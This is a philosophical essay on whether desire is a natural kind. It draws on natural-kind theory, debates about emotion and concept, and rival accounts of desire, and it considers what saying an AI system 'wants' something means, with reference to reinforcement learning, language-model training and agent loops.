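# Is desire a natural kind, and does the answer matter for AI goals?

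## What it means to ask whether desire is a natural kind

A natural kind is a category whose members share properties for a common reason, so that what people learn about some members holds for the rest. Gold is the usual example. A chemist who finds the melting point of one pure sample has found it for all the others. Philosophers disagree about whether desire is a natural kind, and the disagreement affects how to interpret the claim that something "wants to win." A speaker might say this of a person playing chess, a rat competing for food, a chess engine, or a language model (the type of program behind a chatbot) that a user has challenged to a game. It is unclear whether the speaker would be ascribing the same property in each case.

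We can predict a chess computer and a mouse in the same way, by ascribing goals to them. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes a chess computer that is too complex for anyone to predict by following its program. Its opponent does better to assume that it has the goal of checkmate and information about the board, and then work out its most rational move. Similarly, if a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we assume that it wants the cheese and wants to avoid the cat, so we expect it to run towards the cheese. Dennett calls something an "Intentional system" if someone can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, but this definition leaves open whether it really has any.

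The same ambiguity appears in current arguments about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their recent book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 3*, they say an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change, whether or not it has human-style feelings. Soares gives a chess example in *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*: a program that wins however its opponent moves is steering the board toward checkmate, as though it had an inner goal. In *Computers Don't Want*, a reply to the book, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2025) argued that a computer only follows simple instructions and has no wants, and that goal-oriented behaviour in an AI is a property of its training. One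 of his readers asked in return whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation.

The reader has a point. A single neuron has no wants either, and nobody concludes that people have none. But Yudkowsky and Soares have so far only defined a word. They can call steering "wanting", but we still have to find out what else is true of things that steer, such as whether they resist interference or pursue the same outcome next week in a different setting. If wanting is a natural kind that includes machines, the study of people and animals gives some guidance on these questions. Otherwise, each property needs its own evidence.

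### Three accounts of natural kinds

Khalidi's *Natural Kinds* (2024) gives "round and green things" as an example of an uninformative category. It includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which have nothing else in common. "Dog" and "hurricane" are more informative, because once we recognise something as a dog or a hurricane, we can predict much more about it than the features we recognised it by.

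Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam looked for the answer in a hidden essence. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that tastes and quenches thirst like water but has a different chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ. Putnam held that XYZ is not water, and was not water even in 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. "Water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the samples speakers point to, and we need chemistry to find out what makes something the same liquid. Kripke similarly argued that gold is the element with atomic number 79. If its yellow colour turned out to be an optical illusion, we would conclude that gold is not yellow, rather than that there is no gold.

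We can apply the same method to desire. Wanting something has familiar effects: we try to get it, feel pleasure when we get it, and keep thinking about it. Desire is whatever produces those effects in people and animals. On this view, a machine that showed all of these effects but produced them in some other way would not have desires, just as XYZ is not water.

However, the recipe is incomplete. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) sets out Nathan Salmon's objection that facts about how words refer, plus the chemistry of a sample, do not show that all water must be H2O. We must also assume that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure. Few people would dispute that about water. The matching assumption about desire is that two states belong to one kind only if the same mechanism underlies both, and this is nearly all of what is in dispute.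 Putnam later tried to distance his view from Kripke's essentialism, as *Externalism without Essentialism* recounts.

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argued that the members of a natural kind need not share an essence. Members of a species, for example, resemble one another imperfectly, but they have many features of body and behaviour that usually occur together because mechanisms such as interbreeding keep them together. Boyd called such a category a homeostatic property cluster, and held that investigators have to discover which properties and mechanisms count. Some cases are borderline because an individual lacks some of the properties or one of the mechanisms has failed. Boyd thought it a mistake to eliminate borderline cases with a sharp definition, because new species evolve from intermediate populations and such a definition would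 obscure this.

On Boyd's account, then, desire is a natural kind if its marks tend to go together and some mechanism keeps them together. Carl Craver, whose criticism the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, doubts that facts about nature alone determine whether two mechanisms are of the same kind. This doubt matters much more when comparing a brain with a computer program than when comparing two mammalian brains.

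The least demanding account requires only that a kind be useful to a science. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, reports the version that Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder adopt in their work on desire, on which a kind is natural if scientists working at the appropriate level find it useful for explaining, predicting and controlling what minds do. This account is easy to apply, but it makes the verdict depend on the science. "Desire" could be useful in the neuroscience of mammals and no help to engineers who study software. Boyd also tied natural kinds to explanation and prediction, but added that a category is useful because it fits the causal structure of the world. He expected the definition of "gene" to contain few conventional elements and the definition of "fish fork" to be largely arbitrary. The definition of "desire" might fall anywhere between these two.

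### Function and material

Neither Boyd's account nor the usefulness account restricts natural kinds to natural materials. Khalidi notes that many philosophers count money and canoes as natural kinds. A canoe can be made of bark or fibreglass, since what makes it a canoe is largely what it does. Many philosophers say the same about states of mind. In their view, pain is whatever state is prompted by injury and leads to groans and avoidance. David Lewis imagined a Martian whose insides are nothing like ours but who writhes when hurt, and concluded that the Martian is in pain.

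Pober describes the brain's reward system in this style. The system takes in representations of the animal's surroundings and uses a rule to turn them into changes in the value it attaches to things. In mammals, a dopamine circuit in the midbrain carries out this process. But the description doesn't mention cells, so a computer could in principle satisfy it.

Jaegwon Kim raised a serious objection to counting such categories as natural kinds. He compared mental categories that have many different physical bases to jade, a name traders use for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Jerry Fodor answered that a mental state's role defines it, whatever plays that role. That may be right as a definition, but it gives no reason to expect findings about one case to hold for another. Ruth Millikan presses this point in her *Reply to Boyd on Historical Kinds and the Special Sciences* (2014).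 She writes that dogs and people belong to natural kinds, but hearts as such do not, and neither do beliefs that it is raining. Psychologists have to draw up a separate set of generalisations for each kind of creature that has a psychology.

How damaging this is depends on what else must be true of anything that performs a given function. Anything that pumps fluid round a closed circuit, whether a heart or a steel pump, has to create a difference in pressure, but it doesn't have to be made of muscle. For desire, the question is which of its typical features are required by its function and which belong only to some of the things that perform it. Perhaps anything that achieves its aims in a changing world must keep track of means and ends, while pleasure is found only in animals. That is a guess, and evidence could bear on it.

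### Existence, unity and degree

Writers often treat three separate questions as one: whether desires exist, whether desire is unified (its typical features occur together for a common reason), and whether having desires is all-or-nothing.

Paul Churchland denied that beliefs and desires correspond to anything real. He considered everyday psychology a failed theory, like the medieval doctrine that illness comes from an imbalance of four humours. His case rests partly on the mismatch between everyday mental categories and those of neuroscience. But that mismatch mainly bears on whether desire is a single kind of state, rather than whether desires exist. Jade is real even though it is not one mineral. Griffiths, in *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, concludes that emotions are too dissimilar for a single science to cover them all, which is no reason to doubt that people get angry. Similarly, a psychologist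 could decide that desire is several different states, stop using the word in scientific papers, and still want things.

Temperature also shows that unity and all-or-nothing membership are separate matters. As an iron bar heats up, it expands, begins to glow and passes more heat to cooler things that touch it. These changes happen together because they all depend on the motion of the bar's particles. In a simple gas, the average kinetic energy of a molecule as it moves about is (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is a constant. A physicist who knows T can predict a great deal, but there is no point on the scale where things start to be hot. Jade is nearly the reverse. A stone that consists of neither jadeite nor nephrite is not jade, but the stones that do count as jade are of two sorts.

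Strictly, temperature is a quantity rather than a kind. John Stuart Mill remarked that white things do not form a natural kind merely by being white, and the same is true of things at 20 degrees. But Boyd's account of natural kinds also allows for degrees, because his property clusters have borderline members. Stricter accounts do not. Brian Ellis requires that no smooth transition lead from one natural kind to another, as none leads from chlorine, with 17 protons, to argon, with 18. If wanting fades out gradually from people through rats to thermostats, Ellis would have to deny that desire is a natural kind, but Boyd would not. For some categories, there may be no definite answer. Henry Taylor argues that it is indeterminate whether emotions and concepts are natural kinds.

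The strength of a desire is different from the degree to which something has desires at all. A person may want tea only faintly, but there is no doubt that she wants it. The doubtful cases are systems that show only some of the marks of wanting, or show them only in narrow circumstances. Someone who argues that there must be a definite point at which an AI system begins to want things is assuming that a system either has desires or does not, and evidence that desire is unified would not show this.

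### The vocabulary of desire

Philosophers group desires with wishes, intentions, urges and values as "pro-attitudes", states that incline a person toward something. They disagree about whether pro-attitudes are fundamentally one state or many. They also have rival theories of desire itself, which centre on action, pleasure, judgements of goodness, attention or learning. They agree, or nearly agree, on some distinctions.

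Most theories treat belief and desire as attitudes to propositions, that is, to ways things might be. A chess player can believe that she will win, and she can want it to be the case that she wins. Stating the full proposition makes clear what would satisfy the desire. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. The word "tea" leaves open whether she wants to drink it or just have it, and when. If she wants to drink some soon, the full proposition is that she drinks some tea soon. "Wants to win" is similarly loose, since one player would be happy for her opponent to fall ill and forfeit, while another would feel cheated. Some philosophers answer that people and animals often just want tea, or food, and that an animal may be unable to grasp a proposition at all.

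Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers, following Elizabeth Anscombe, call direction of fit. A belief, like a statement, is wrong if it does not match the world, whereas a desire, like an order, is satisfied by a change in the world. Philosophers do not agree on how to explain this difference without these comparisons.

A desire is intrinsic if someone wants a thing at least partly for its own sake, and instrumental if they want it as a means to something else. A chess player wants her opponent's rook because taking it will help her win. She may want to win both for its own sake and for the prize money.

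Finally, a desire is occurrent while it is playing some role in a person's mind and standing while it is not. Someone who wants new skates for three months may think about them only now and then. The desire is occurrent at those times and standing the rest of the time. Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real and that a standing desire is just a disposition to form them. If they are right, a program that is inactive between requests has no real desires during that time.

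### Reinforcement learning, language models and agents

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward signal that scores the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever turned out better than expected. According to Pober, the brain's reward system continually computes the reward it is receiving and the reward it had predicted, and learns from the difference, called the reward prediction error. In the simplest case, the error is r − V, where r is the reward received and V the reward predicted, and the system moves V a fraction of the way toward r. If it predicted 2, received 3 and moves a tenth of the way, its next prediction is 2.1. Engineers train game-playing programs on the same principle, with a reward of, for example, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. "Reward" here is a technical term for whatever triggers this learning, and it does not imply that anything enjoys it.

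A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, which developers first train to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that training reinforces the model in proportion to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. A model that gave the correct word a probability of 0.9 scores about −0.1, and one that gave it 0.01 scores about −4.6, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply. Accurate probabilities also earn the highest average score. If something happens with frequency q and the model gives it probability p, the average score is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is highest when p equals q.

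Developers usually train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or automatic graders approve of. To make an agent, they run the model in a loop. Software gives the model a task, then repeatedly carries out the actions it writes, such as running code or searching the web, and feeds back the results until the task is finished.

This complicates the claim "the system wants to win" when it is made about a language model, because "the system" could mean the network alone or the network together with the software around it. A network trained only to predict the records of weak players' games should give high probability to a blunder wherever such players tend to blunder. But if software tries out each move the network suggests and discards the losing ones, the two together could play to win.

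## How emotion and concept came to be denied the status of natural kinds

Philosophers have used the same form of argument against "emotion" and against "concept", the psychologist's word for the knowledge a person draws on when thinking about dogs, say, or water. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A word for a state of mind picks out a causal role: what usually brings the state about and what the state usually leads to.
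2. Scientists look for whatever plays that role in people and animals.
3. Several unlike mechanisms turn out to play it.
4. What scientists learn about one of these mechanisms does not hold for the others.
5. So scientists should stop using the word.

Pober traces the method behind this argument to Griffiths's 1997 book *What Emotions Really Are*. Griffiths borrowed Putnam's idea that a word comes with a stereotype, the properties people already associate with it. The stereotype of water is a clear liquid that quenches thirst. The stereotype of a mental state is its causal role. If one neural kind plays that role, we identify the mental state with it, and whatever neuroscientists discover about the neural kind is true of the mental state. If no single neural kind plays the role, the word has no place in scientific explanation. Pober calls this method natural kindism, a name he takes from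 Timothy Schroeder. Schroeder has used the method to argue that desire is a natural kind, so it can support a category as well as undermine one. Everyone who uses the method accepts the first two premises, but they disagree about the rest.

The standard illustration is jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. They have different origins, so a geologist who wants to know how much jade an unexplored deposit holds has to make a separate prediction for each. Griffiths says that "jade" partially refers to each mineral, and that "emotion" likewise partially refers to more than one kind.

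He adds the example of vitamins, which are well defined as substances that people need and cannot make, or can make only in favourable conditions. But vitamins are chemically diverse and do different jobs in the body, so it would not be sensible to investigate the nature of vitamins in general. Finding a definition that covers every emotion would therefore not show that emotion is a natural kind.

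### Emotion

Griffiths asks us to imagine feeling a sharp poke in the back while waiting outside a nightclub. You spin round with a threatening expression, and your body prepares to fight. Griffiths calls this response an affect program. It is fast, automatic and brief, and it depends on old brain structures that we share with many other vertebrates. Deep guilt about years of fault-finding in your marriage involves much more thought. It can last through a long divorce negotiation and influence which demands you give in to. Griffiths first called such states "higher cognitive emotions", but later preferred "complex emotions" because the older name suggested that he had a theory of them.

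Some complex emotions share a name and a function with an affect program. All the varieties of fear, for example, are responses to danger. Griffiths thinks a shared function is not enough to make a category useful to psychology, and he draws on evolutionary biology to explain why. Traits that descend from a common ancestor tend to have similar mechanisms, even where their uses have changed. Joseph LeDoux, for example, could base an account of fear in the human brain largely on experiments with rats. An octopus also responds to danger, but its fear evolved separately and may work differently, since natural selection can produce different mechanisms for the same function. Because psychologists want to know about mechanisms, Griffiths says, they do better with categories based on ancestry than with categories based on function.

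Several critics have defended emotion as a single category. One proposal is that complex emotions are basic ones with thought added. Louis Charland argues that all emotions share a process that produces feeling. Griffiths replies that a category defined by this process is far too wide, because it would also include hunger, thirst and pain, and probably desires and preferences. He compares it to the category of chemical substances, which includes alloys, mixtures and pure elements. These all consist of atoms, but chemistry advanced by distinguishing them.

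Griffiths also points out that either of the two sorts of process can occur without the other. Someone with a phobia fears something they know is harmless. People with "flattened affect" can apparently judge that a situation is dangerous or insulting without having the usual bodily response. Psychologists call this a dissociation, meaning that one mark of a state is missing or altered while another remains.

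Martha Nussbaum proposes that all emotions are judgements about what matters to us. Griffiths replies with the case of a footballer who loses the ball because an opponent grabs his shirt, and who angrily turns on the opponent. A quick process in the player's brain registers an offence and prepares an attack in one step. Griffiths thinks calling this a judgement is misleading, because a judgement is about how things are, and what we then do depends on our desires.

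After these arguments, basic fear and basic anger still count as natural kinds. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett challenged this in *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?* (2006). If a single mechanism produces the scowl, the rise in blood pressure, the urge to hit someone and the feeling of anger, these should appear and vary together. Psychologists ordinarily treat a strong correlation between measures as a sign of a common cause.

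No study had measured face, voice, body, action and feeling all at once, but many had measured two or three of them. Their results ranged from modest correlations to none, and some correlations were negative. People's faces and their reports of what they felt agreed best, but even that correlation was usually small to moderate. One study was an exception, reporting effect sizes of .73 and .74 for amusement and sadness, where 0 would mean no relation. But researchers who looked only at how pleasant and how intense an experience was had found effect sizes of .76 to .90. Barrett suspects that the good results for particular emotions partly reflect these broader dimensions. Amusement is pleasant and sadness is not, so a measure of pleasantness alone would tell them apart.

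Questionnaire results were similar. People who report a lot of sadness also tend to report a lot of fear, so much so that separate scales for the two often measure nothing distinct. The best evidence that emotions are natural kinds came from studies in which people matched photographs of faces to emotion words. Across cultures they chose the expected word 58 per cent of the time on average, well above chance, and 79 per cent for happiness. Barrett objects that many of these studies used posed, exaggerated faces and a short list of words to choose from. Accuracy drops when people judge spontaneous expressions.

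Barrett set out to collect evidence against the prevailing view, because others had already reviewed the evidence for it, so her review was not meant to be balanced. She also allows that any of several other explanations for the weak correlations may be right: people hide their feelings, the responses run at different speeds, and laboratory events may be too mild to set off a full emotion. Weak correlations would not settle the matter by themselves anyway, because the same mechanism could be at work in a driver who shakes his fist and a manager who sits seething in a meeting, even though they look quite different.

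This is partly why the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychologist Carroll Izard objected to Barrett's conclusions. *Of Mice and Men*, the reply by Barrett, Lindquist and colleagues, discusses how correlational studies compare with experiments, among other issues. An experimenter who could switch on a brain circuit and produce the whole pattern of anger would have better evidence of a common cause than someone who waits for the pattern to occur.

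Barrett and Griffiths accept the third premise for different reasons. Griffiths finds several mechanisms that each produce a complete emotion, while Barrett finds no mechanism that ties the marks of anger together. Griffiths therefore divides emotion into narrower categories, whereas Barrett recommended that researchers turn to the broader category of "core affect", roughly how pleasant and how worked up a person feels.

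The philosopher Andrea Scarantino reexamined her evidence and concluded that it does not support this move. In his view, neither core affect nor everyday categories such as anger are natural kinds, and scientists should split both until they reach groups whose members are alike enough to support prediction and explanation. Anger might then include several natural kinds without being one itself. But it is hard to know when to stop splitting. In *Some Further Thoughts on Emotions and Natural Kinds*, Scarantino (2012) admits that if a theory determines which similarities count, it is unclear how anyone could show, independently of a theory, that two instances of anger are too dissimilar to belong together.

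The dispute continues. Barrett now holds that people construct emotions by categorising their own state, and that no brain system is dedicated to any one emotion. Other researchers have revised the theory of basic emotions to meet the criticisms. Taylor (2018), in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*, suggests looking at how the general category of emotion helps working scientists, and uses some experiments on lambs as an example. The idea that all emotions are appraisals of a situation gave the experimenters a reason to look for emotional reactions in lambs. But they tested the narrower predictions that a sudden event would make a lamb startle and raise its heart rate, and that an unfamiliar one would make it turn and look. Taylor concludes that the general category is too useful to dismiss, but not useful enough to make emotion clearly a natural kind. That seems a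 fair description of these experiments, though they are only one line of research.

### Concepts

Edouard Machery applied the argument to concepts in a 2009 book. In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, he takes the causal role of concepts from how psychologists use the word, rather than from everyday speech. By his definition, a person's concept of dogs is the information about dogs that comes to mind by default, in any context, when they classify things, reason or understand a sentence.

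Machery argues that three quite different things fit this definition. A prototype is statistical information about what dogs are typically like. Exemplars are memories of particular dogs, such as Fido and Rover. A theory is causal knowledge, for instance about why dogs behave as they do. He thinks most of us have all three for most categories and often use them differently. We compare a new animal with a prototype or with remembered exemplars, but we use a theory to reason about causes.

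His evidence is that each of the three explains results that the others do not explain well. When people judge whether what is true of some members of a category is true of the rest, they often go by how similar or typical those members are. But when psychologists asked landscapers, taxonomists and park workers such questions about trees, these experts tended to reason about causal mechanisms. Machery and a colleague also asked people whether tomatoes are, "in a sense", a fruit and, "in a sense", not a fruit. Between 20 and 80 per cent of participants agreed with both, depending on the pair of sentences. Machery attributes this to a person's theory of tomatoes giving one answer and their prototype giving the other.

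Critics replied that these could be parts of one concept. Machery says that parts of one concept should not lead a person to conflicting judgments that they regard as equally authoritative. His reply therefore depends on the tomato result, which is not very strong. The phrase "in a sense" makes it easy to agree with both statements, and Machery concedes that there is no clear evidence that people would do so without it. Some of the evidence for prototypes is also in dispute. Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki reanalysed experiments that seemed to require prototypes and found that a less restricted version of the exemplar model fit the results better without them.

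David Danks, another critic, showed that all three can be represented with graphical models, a mathematical framework in which a network of points and links stands for the relations among features. Machery was not persuaded that this makes them one kind. Ecologists use differential equations to describe predators and prey, neuroscientists to describe nerve impulses, and economists to describe money, but nobody concludes that these are one kind of process. He is surely right that a shared formalism is not enough, though it would be different if the framework predicted something new about all three.

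Weiskopf, in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, accepts that concepts are of several types but holds that they still form a functional kind, one whose members belong together because of what they do. Only creatures with concepts can combine them freely into new thoughts, bring together information from different domains, and think about things that are not in front of them. Weiskopf says it was a discovery that these abilities depend on concepts, since behaviourists tried to explain the abilities without concepts and failed. Machery agrees that concepts are a functional kind, but he thinks such a kind belongs in science only if many generalisations hold for its members or the word for it is useful in some other way.

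Taylor finds that Weiskopf and Machery disagree mainly about how much detail the members of a kind must share. Weiskopf notes that all concepts can combine with others, as "wooden" and "spoon" do. Machery replies that prototypes, exemplars and theories play different parts in this combination. These claims can both be true, and Boyd's account does not settle the disagreement because it does not specify how many properties the members must share or how finely to distinguish between mechanisms.

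Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, questions the definition that Machery began with. He sees no good reason to count only information that comes to mind in every context as part of a concept, and notes that many psychologists now let a concept vary with the situation. He also argues that the content of our information does not by itself explain how we recognise a dog. Knowing that dogs bark helps only if our memory supplies this information at the right moment. The important question for psychology is therefore how memory is organised to do this, and he argues that prototypes, exemplars and theories do not differ in that respect. He concludes that there is at present no reason to give up the word "concept".

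### Dropping the word

Even if the critics are right that emotion and concept are both fragmented, meaning that no common reason explains why the marks of either occur together, it does not follow that scientists should drop the words. Ramsey, in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, distinguishes breaking up a kind, as Griffiths does, from eliminating it, as Churchland does. Ramsey notes the irony that philosophers who break up kinds complain that a single label covers unlike things, yet use the single label "eliminativism" for both their own view and Churchland's.

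Machery argues for dropping the word "concept" on practical grounds, without claiming that concepts are unreal. He presumes that scientists should drop a term that fails to name a natural kind unless the benefits of keeping it clearly outweigh the drawbacks. He thinks "concept" does harm because it encourages psychologists to look for features that all concepts share and to argue over whether concepts are "really" prototypes or exemplars. When they need a general expression, they can speak of bodies of knowledge used in higher cognition.

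Weiskopf doubts that this substitute would work. The visual system may store prototypes too, and psychologists need some way to say how these differ from the prototypes we think with. If they say only the latter belong to "higher" cognition, they have to explain "higher", and the obvious explanation is that it involves concepts. Hampton, in *Concept talk cannot be avoided*, adds that prototypes, exemplars and theories work closely together in the mind, and that researchers need the general word to study how. Machery answers that they can simply ask how the three are organised. He seems to be right about this, but it shows only that the word is dispensable, not that it does harm.

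The same questions arise about many terms besides "emotion" and "concept". *What Emotions Really Are* led Dominic Murphy and Stephen Stich, in *Griffiths Elimination and Psychopathology*, to explore similar arguments about the categories of mental disorder. Taylor and Vickers (2015), in *Conceptual Fragmentation and the Rise of Eliminativism*, summarise twenty debates in which philosophers have proposed to divide or discard a term. They recommend deciding case by case, because whether a term does more harm than good depends on the discussion in which people use it. The word "vitamin" supports this recommendation. It would be of little help to a chemist predicting the structure of an unfamiliar compound, but a doctor can tell a patient to take more vitamins without misleading anybody.

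### What the argument would need against desire

To use this argument against desire, a critic would have to say what role desire plays before looking at its mechanisms. If a desire is anything that inclines a creature to act, the urge to sneeze and the ambition to become a judge are both desires, and they unsurprisingly have different causes. If a desire is defined as a state of one particular brain circuit, no evidence could show that desire has several mechanisms. Griffiths could start from episodes that people already agree to call fear or anger. Rival theories of desire share no such starting point, so a critic who picks one of them in advance may also be deciding the conclusion.

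The critic would then have to show that different kinds of mechanism each play the whole role. A mechanic can disable a car's engine or its steering without affecting the other, but they are still parts of one car. Experimenters have also found dissociations in motivation, and for each one we have to ask whether it separates two kinds of desire or two parts of one. Griffiths's example of phobia is stronger evidence than most dissociations, because the person goes through a whole episode of fear without judging that anything is dangerous. Alternatively, the critic could follow Barrett and show that the marks of desire seldom occur together in ordinary life. This would require measuring several marks in the same people at the same time, with evidence that the measures could detect a connection if there was one.

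It would help to have an actual example of a finding that fails to carry over from one desire to another, such as something scientists have established about hunger that is false of ambition. Whether desire is a natural kind may also depend on the science. Griffiths says that pets are not a natural kind for a physiologist, though they might be for someone studying domestication. Similarly, desire could be useful for predicting what people will choose but useless for predicting which of their brain cells are active.

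If similar function is a poor guide to mechanism in the octopus, it is a worse one in a computer program, which has no common ancestor with us. A critic could grant that desire is one kind in mammals and still deny that anything we know about it applies to programs. Pointing out that the same equations describe both would not answer this critic, for the reason Machery gave Danks.

Even if the critic is right about all of this, psychologists would have reason to give up the word "desire" only if the critic could also show that it misleads them, perhaps by making them look for a single cause behind choices that have several.

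## What a desire is: the rival accounts and their test cases

Nora, the tea drinker from the earlier example, will probably put the kettle on. She finds the thought of tea pleasant, her mind keeps returning to it, and having some seems to her a good idea. Philosophers have based theories of desire on each of these effects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets most of them out as definitions. In everyday terms, they are:

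- Action: to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will make it more likely. Robert Stalnaker holds that this disposition is all there is to desire. Michael Smith thinks it is necessary, but allows that a desire may also include a disposition to feel pleasure.
- Pleasure: to want something is to be disposed to feel pleased when you believe it is so, and displeased when you believe it is not. Galen Strawson comes close to this view. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, revises it so that the pleasure comes from imagining the thing.
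- Value: to want something is for it to appear good to you, according to Graham Oddie. Gregory (2017), in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, holds that to want to do something is to believe that you have a reason to do it, meaning that something counts in favour of it.
- Attention: you want something if it keeps coming to mind in a favourable light, so that you keep noticing what seems to count in favour of it. Thomas Scanlon offers this as one way of having a desire, and not as a complete theory.
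- Cluster: to want something is to have enough of these tendencies, and others like them. For David Lewis, a desire is an inner state that plays enough of these roles. For Donald Davidson, it is enough that the creature as a whole behaves in the right ways.

Timothy Schroeder has another theory, that desire is a form of learning driven by reward, but he argues for it from neuroscience.

All these accounts agree about Nora. To choose between them, philosophers describe people and creatures who have some of these tendencies and lack others.

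### Radioman

Most philosophers since Hume have assumed the action account, though few have defended it in detail. In the *Introduction* to a volume of essays on desire, Lauria and Deonna (2017) call it the main dogma of the subject. The definition mentions belief because a cruder version, which says you want whatever you are disposed to bring about, implies that a woman who stutters wants to stutter.

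Adding belief does not remove every problem of this sort. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, and who is so nervous that she becomes disposed to serve that way, though she does not want to double fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau can handle this case because they define a desire as a state whose biological function is to produce action, and a belief about double faults does not have the function of causing them.

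Warren Quinn gave a harder example. He imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees to be off. Philosophers now call someone in this state Radioman. Radioman doesn't turn radios on to hear music, news or anything else. On Stalnaker's account, he wants radios to be on. Oddie thinks Radioman doesn't want this, because he sees nothing good about radios being on. On the pleasure account he doesn't want it either, since the thought of a working radio gives him no pleasure.

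Quinn was arguing about reasons. He thought that Radioman's state gave Radioman no reason to turn on a radio, even if doing so had no downside. Smithies adds the premise that if you want something for its own sake, you always have some reason to pursue it, and concludes that Radioman can't want to turn on radios, since he has no reason to.

Smith can accept this. He says that Radioman lacks a disposition to feel pleasure when his aim is achieved, and his version of the action account allows for that. Stalnaker's version doesn't, so its defenders have to say that Radioman has a desire, but a pointless one. This is more plausible than it sounds, because Scanlon, Joseph Raz and Derek Parfit all dispute Smithies's premise. If they are right, Radioman could have a desire with no reason to act on it. Many philosophers would still have the impression that he doesn't really want the radios on, but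 that impression is all that remains of the objection, and it isn't an argument against Stalnaker's version.

### The Weather Watchers

Strawson's Weather Watchers seem to have desire without motivation, the reverse of Radioman's case. They are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground, who take a deep interest in the local weather. They have thoughts and emotions, but their bodies cannot produce any behaviour, and Strawson stipulates that they are not even disposed to behave in any way. If they nevertheless want the sun to come out, then having a desire does not require a disposition to act.

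Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker reply that the Weather Watchers have no desires. They add to the action account the condition that you want something only if there is at least one kind of act that you do not think useless for bringing it about. This rules out the Weather Watchers, but it seems to rule out too much, because a widower who knows that nothing can bring his wife back would not count as wanting her back.

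Another reply is that the Weather Watchers would act if they could. Strawson answers that we cannot credit a thing with a disposition to do something just because it would do it if turned into an agent. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, gives the example of his habit of applauding at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A heap of the chemicals in his body would also applaud if assembled into him, but the heap has no disposition to applaud. Milligan accepts that a paralysed person keeps her dispositions, because she is still an agent. A Weather Watcher, who already has beliefs and feelings, seems more like the paralysed person than the heap.

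Smithies supposes that the Weather Watchers come to believe they can change the weather by prayer. He says they would then have a reason to pray but no motivation to do so. But silent prayer doesn't need a body that moves. If they would pray for sun, they are disposed to act after all, at least in their minds. If they wouldn't, even while believing that prayer would bring the sunshine they enjoy imagining, it is much less obvious that they want it. Strawson's example is most convincing if action means only moving about, which is how he meant it.

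The pleasure account can explain the Weather Watchers, and so can Oddie's, since sunshine can appear good to a creature that cannot move. They are harder for Gregory's account to explain. He analyses only desires to do something, and assumes that other desires are really desires to bring something about. So a Weather Watcher who wants sunshine, but knows she can't bring anything about, would have to believe she has a reason to bring it about anyway.

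### Wishes about the past

We can wish that we had never been born, or that we had taken a different job. These less exotic cases are a problem for the action account. Someone who believes that nothing can change the past is trivially disposed to do whatever he believes would change it, because there is nothing he believes would. This is true both of past events he regrets and of those he doesn't care about, so the definition as it stands doesn't distinguish between them.

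Defenders of the account sometimes say that these attitudes are wishes and not true desires. Milligan answers with an example. Suppose your friend has written a paper arguing that Torter, a strange substance detected on a distant planet, is H2O. You want your friend to be right, so once you understand the paper, you also want Torter to be H2O, for your friend's sake. This desire is sincere, even though you can do nothing about what Torter is made of and may not otherwise care enough to be frustrated by that. Milligan thinks this is a better example than grief, because grieving people usually are disposed to do things, even if none of them could bring the dead person back.

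The other defence is that people with such wishes would act if they believed they could. David Wall argues that these dispositions exist, even though reasonable people are unlikely ever to act on them. Milligan objects that this stretches the idea of a disposition too far. But he admits that a disposition can depend on a change in belief, since even a man disposed to applaud at the end of an opera must first come to believe that it has ended.

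Wall's defence seems good enough for most regrets. A woman who would send a warning to her younger self if she thought it would arrive differs from one who wouldn't bother, and we would naturally say that only the first wants her past to have been different. The defence works less well for some of Schroeder's examples. An applicant might want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. It is hard to say what she would do to bring that about, even if she thought she could.

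### Trouble for the other accounts

Smithies's version of the pleasure account gives the expected answer in all three cases. It also explains how we know what we want. You can find out whether you want another glass of wine by imagining having one and noticing how you feel, but to find out what other people want, you have to watch or ask them. If desires are dispositions to act, we need a further explanation of how you learn about them from a feeling.

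He replaced believing with imagining in his account because of cases like Charlotte's. She once saw an unusual sport in a bar and wants to watch it again, but only while she is unsure whether she will get the chance. She would lose interest as soon as she found out either way. She is therefore not disposed to be pleased when she believes that her desire will be satisfied, but she enjoys imagining it.

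The account has awkward results elsewhere. Fred Feldman describes Bob, who has to carry a case of beer home in the hot sun because his car has broken down, and a man who does his duty without taking any pleasure in it. Smithies says that Bob may be pleased to be making progress towards his beer, but that if neither man takes any pleasure in the thought of what he does, neither wants to do it. He also accepts that animals unable to imagine alternatives have likes and dislikes but no desires. On this account, researchers who hoped to learn about desire from simple animals would first have to find out whether those animals can imagine alternatives.

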